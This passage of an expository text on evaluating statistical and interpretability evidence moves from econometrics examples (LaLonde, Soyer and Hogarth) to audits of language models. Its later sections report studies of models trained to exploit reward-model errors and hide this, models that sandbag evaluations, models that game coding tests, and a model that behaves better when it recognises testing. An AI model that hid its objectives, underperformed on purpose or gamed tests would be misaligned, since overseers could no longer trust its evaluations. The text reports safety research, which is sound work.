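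Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the analyst makes different choices. Leamer tried it on data about executions and murders, using five sets of opinions about which variables belonged in the equation. Only one set consistently showed executions reducing murders, regardless of which doubtful variables he included. The method exposes fragile results, but it can also reject sound ones, because a single bad model among thousands may reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

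Epidemiology has a more encouraging example. In the 1950s some scientists suspected that an unknown trait made people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out in 1959 how common this trait would have to be. Suppose it multiplies the risk of cancer by r, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have it. If smoking itself did nothing, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk would be

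(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1))

When the trait is more common among smokers, this ratio is below p₁/p₀, however large r is. Smokers had about nine times the risk, so to explain this, the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among them. Nobody knew of any such trait, and later evidence confirmed that smoking causes lung cancer. The calculation worked because the effect was so large. Many ordinary confounders could explain a ratio of 1.3, like the median in the red-card study.

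Preregistration means publishing a plan for the analysis before seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but treatments seem unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse.

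A preregistered plan still reflects one team's choices, and another team might have chosen differently. Preregistration is also harder to enforce in interpretability, because a researcher can privately run an experiment in a few minutes and then register a plan that is sure to succeed. Researchers can do the same with regressions on public data. A plan is more convincing if the researcher commits to testing it on prompts or models that don't exist yet.

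Null models have helped economists too. Marianne Bertrand, Esther Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) assigned imaginary laws to US states at random and estimated their effects on women's wages. They used the standard method of the time, which compares changes in states with and without a law. Up to 45% of the imaginary laws had a statistically significant effect, when the rate should have been 5%, because the method treated successive years in a state as unrelated. Correcting for this brought the rate close to 5% when there were enough states. This is strong evidence that null models are useful, because the researchers could see both the failure and the improvement.

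Interpretability researchers can build a wider range of null models than economists can. They can randomize the weights of the whole network, a single block of layers or everything except the embeddings, or they can use a copy from partway through training. The right choice depends on the claim. Suppose a probe for deception performs better on the trained network than on any of 100 networks with random weights. This shows that training gave the network something the probe can use, but adding more random networks can't show that the probe is detecting deception. Showing that requires contrasting prompts of the kind described earlier.

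## Tests in which the right answer was known

Researchers have tested whether people with access to a model's parameters reach an answer that is already known. LaLonde (1986) did this for regression in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, using a job programme whose effect an experiment had already measured.

### A job programme with a measured effect

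In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs and counselling to Americans who had great difficulty finding work, including women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. The organisers randomly assigned qualified applicants to the programme or to a control group that got no help. After the programme, men who had taken part earned $5,976 a year and men in the control group earned $5,090, so the estimated effect was $886 for men, compared with $851 for women.

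LaLonde then set the control group aside and replaced it with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do. He fitted the standard regressions of the time. The table gives some of the estimated effects on yearly earnings, in 1982 dollars:

| Regression | Random control group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no adjustment | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
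| Men, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Men, adjusted for all recorded variables, including earlier earnings | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |
| Women, no adjustment | 851 | −3,357 | −3,363 |
| Women, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 861 | −2,143 | −2,650 |
| Women, adjusted for all recorded variables, including earlier earnings | 854 | 1,664 | 536 |

The choice of regression made little difference with the random control group, but with the surveys it could change the estimated effect from a loss of $15,578 to a loss of $1,228. The men in the surveys had earned about $19,000 and $14,000 on average in 1975, while the men in the programme had earned about $3,000, and the regressions couldn't fully correct for such a large difference. A government that relied on the most thorough regression for men would have concluded that the programme probably lowered their earnings.

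The experiment's own estimate for men had a standard error of $476, so the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to $1,800. This range still excludes most of the survey-based estimates for men in the table.

LaLonde also estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training. The right answer was zero, because training can't change past earnings. The adjusted estimate for men was −$21 with the random control group, but −$7,624 and −$4,654 with comparison groups from the surveys. Economists now call this a placebo test. It can reveal a bad comparison group even without an experiment, but it requires the data as well as the coefficients.

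### Later attempts to recover the experimental result

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much more accurate estimates for the same programme. They compared participants only with people from the surveys who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics is in the programme. They limited the analysis to men whose 1974 earnings were known. In this group of 185 participants, the experimental effect was $1,794, and their estimates came close to it.

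Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed the data with ten methods, including recent ones based on machine learning. After they removed people who had no close match in the other group, the methods' estimates were much closer to one another, but not always to the experimental result. With one survey, the estimates clustered around the experimental figure for the remaining men, $1,911. With the other, every estimate was negative while the experimental figure was $306, though the estimates were so imprecise that chance could explain the difference.

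Even the successful comparison failed the placebo test, since all the methods produced a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings. They also did badly for particular kinds of men, which an accurate average can hide because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the full sample, the effects estimated from the survey ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, depending on a man's characteristics, while those estimated from the experiment ranged from −$236 to $3,817.

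Dehejia and Wahba's data became a standard test for new methods. Imbens and Xu call the pairing of this data with the more favourable survey an outlier, and think its success may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". In LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates from modern methods are still negative.

Imbens and Xu are more favourable to regression than LaLonde was. They think modern methods can give highly credible estimates when researchers understand who received the treatment and why, and when placebo tests support the comparison. Their example is a study of lottery winners, which had earnings records for the six years before each win and passed the placebo tests. As in the hormone therapy case, the coefficients alone didn't show which studies to trust.

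### Economists reading regression tables

Readers can also go wrong when the regression is right. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth (2012), in *The Illusion of Predictability*, gave 257 academic economists the results of a regression with one input. In one version it was approximately:

outcome = 0.32 + 1.001 × input

The 95% interval for the coefficient was narrow, from about 0.94 to 1.07, but the input explained only half of the variation in the outcome. Soyer and Hogarth asked how large a person's input must be for the outcome to exceed zero with 95% probability. The answer is about (1.645 × 29 − 0.32) / 1.001, or 47, because individual outcomes varied around the regression line with a standard deviation of about 29. Someone who looks only at the coefficient might think that almost any positive input is enough.

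The share of economists who got this wrong depended on how Soyer and Hogarth presented the results:

| What the economists saw | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The usual table of coefficients and standard errors | 72% |
| The table and a graph of the data | 61% |
| The graph alone | 3% |

The table contained enough information to work out the answer. Many of the economists seem to have confused how precisely the coefficient was estimated with how predictable one person's outcome was. More data improves the precision but not the predictability. The graph made the spread of outcomes obvious, but most people who were given both the graph and the table still got the answer wrong.

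*An Illusion of Predictability in Scientific Results* (Sam Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar confusion in three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. When a chart showed only how precisely researchers had estimated an average, readers tended to overestimate the treatment's effect. Their estimates were more accurate when the chart also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

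### Apartment prices and visible coefficients

An auditor also has to notice when a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether visible coefficients help with this. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

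In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same prediction for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come mainly from what people saw.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two coefficients guessed best, by about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups combined (calculated from the published test statistics). Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, worse even than those who saw none. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. This supports Lipton's point that a linear model stops being easy to simulate as it grows, and eight inputs were already too many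 for these participants.

Being able to simulate the model didn't lead people to use it better. For ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-input model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-input model without them. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the predictions.

The test of error detection used an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, which was clearly too much. Anyone who could see the bathroom coefficient could have worked out why. Yet people who saw the two-input model's coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. In general, people who saw coefficients corrected the mistake less than people who didn't.

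The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in a second experiment, where the researchers scaled the prices to typical American levels. These effects are small to moderate, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the earlier difference. The coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, and people who could simulate the model well may have held on to their own guess of its prediction, which was too high.

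The fourth experiment dropped the step in which people guessed the prediction. People who saw coefficients still corrected the mistake less, by almost 0.4 standard deviations, so holding on to a guess can't fully explain the difference. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. This fits the idea that too much detail distracted people, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

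The experiments suggest that an auditor should form an independent estimate before looking at the model and have some way of picking out unusual cases. They don't show that coefficients are useless to an auditor, because the participants, unlike the doctors who questioned the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, were not experts, and nobody had asked them to check an odd rule.

### An auditing game with a hidden objective

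For neural networks, researchers usually create the right answer by training a model to have a particular flaw. They then ask investigators who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed to study disease.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. For example, the language model had learned that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate made no sense. The researchers also trained the language model not to reveal this objective.

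Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three with its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

The game shows that full access to a model and its training data can be enough to find a hidden objective. It is unclear how much of the success came from looking inside the network, because the only team without access to the internals also lacked the training data, which included documents describing the reward model's errors.

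The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Some of its models had learned to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, and investigators couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones. Briefly training a model on a correct answer brought back the hidden abilities, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had done badly on purpose.

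### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3, including flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. Each behaviour had four versions trained in different ways, making 56 models in all.

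The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Success rates across all the models included:

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the target model to continue | No | 58.0% |
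| A second model helps get the target model to write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings for the target model's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Five tools that used the model's internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

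Results for individual behaviours varied more. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder whose features pointed to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two methods that used only inputs and outputs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this, but getting the model to write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

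Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the investigation. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. Autoencoder features clearly referred to the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In other cases, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might use the same tools better.

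### Predictions from models that explain themselves, or don't

A tool for looking inside a model may appear useful only because the investigator didn't ask the model the right questions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a benchmark to distinguish this from real usefulness. They trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following hidden rules. Each input had ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them.

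Researchers trained some copies of a model to explain their own decisions correctly, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident but false one. An AI investigator saw ten of one copy's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and had to predict that copy's other decisions.

When the explanations were correct, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each part of the input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which converts the network's internal activations directly into scores for words) gave no reliable benefit.

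Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help:

improvement in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision beyond what the investigator can learn from the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02, the best possible improvement is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule completely, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. The limit assumes that the investigator uses all the information as well as possible, so a tool might help a poor investigator by more.

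Because Zhong and colleagues knew each rule, they could also examine why most tools failed. The scores from gradient-based tools depended on whether the rule used a fact, while the other tools' output mostly reflected which fact it was and its value. For instance, the network must represent a car's colour to read the input, even if colour doesn't affect its decision. This difference between the information a network contains and the information it uses also causes problems for probes.

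### Networks with known circuits

Researchers who plant a rule in a model know the right answer about its behaviour, but not which components carry out the rule. Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They trained chosen parts of each network to perform the steps of a known algorithm, and trained the other parts to have no effect on the output. Researchers can score a method for finding circuits by whether it identifies the chosen parts.

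Such a benchmark can expose a bad search method, but success on it doesn't show that a method will work equally well on ordinary language models. The training of the benchmark's networks removes much of what makes ordinary models hard to explain. For example, the parts outside the circuit can't take over its work or counteract it.

### How the planting affects the result

Test results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same three harmless habits in small models in several ways. The models made false claims about baking cakes, favoured Italian food or mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

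Even so, how easily internal tools could detect a habit varied greatly with the training method, and no method consistently produced the habits that were easiest to detect. In the most realistic version, the researchers built the habit into data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. The habit was often harder to detect in these models, and usually much harder still in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

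This suggests that many benchmarks make internal tools look better than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues have the same worry about their own models, because narrow training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a network, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

However, planting a hidden rule in a model can also make a tool look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training models to follow hidden rules had damaged some of their other abilities. For 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models that gave no explanations, a score for ordinary conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a score for how natural their written reasoning looked had fallen to 47%.

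Wang and colleagues retrained these models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored much of the general ability they had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. Zhong and colleagues had argued that tools that do poorly on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed with real hidden objectives. That argument is weaker if the original training damaged the signals that some tools rely on.

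The relationship doesn't hold for every behaviour. Wang and colleagues also planted medical biases in models that answered clinical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. They audited 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped the investigator find the racial bias, but pushing activations towards honesty made the investigator worse at finding the age bias, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. An internal tool revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

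An investigator without internal tools did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79). This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that internal tools add little when a model's own explanation is true. In practice, however, an auditor doesn't know in advance whether the explanation is true.

New methods for analysing the job-training data looked reliable on one convenient dataset but did worse on other groups from the same programme. Interpretability researchers could likewise overestimate their tools if they develop them on one collection of planted behaviours. LaLonde could compare regressions with an experiment on a real programme, but nobody has independently measured a real model's hidden objectives, or even knows whether it has any.

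### Judgements about models in use

Developers have begun to use internal evidence when they decide whether to release a model, mostly to check their tests of its behaviour. An early example is Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use. Researchers suppressed activations associated with recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often.

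This experiment was a good use of access to a network's internals, because the researchers could not have done it by sending the model messages. Like other interventions on activations, it may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested. It gave the researchers a reason to trust their behavioural tests less, but it couldn't replace those tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a broader safety judgement in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that the claim was right.

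But METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to their training or to Anthropic's safeguards. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

A model that can't carry out a dangerous plan is safe in that respect whether or not it has one, so an argument from limited ability doesn't require anyone to know what the model is trying to do. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers will then need better evidence about what their models would choose to do.

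Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think internal evidence is needed because a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests. But they treat interpretability as one of many methods to use alongside those tests, not as a guarantee of safety. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation, tools that fail once a model is in use, and attackers using interpretability to find a model's weaknesses. They also note that time and money spent on interpretability are not available for other safety work.
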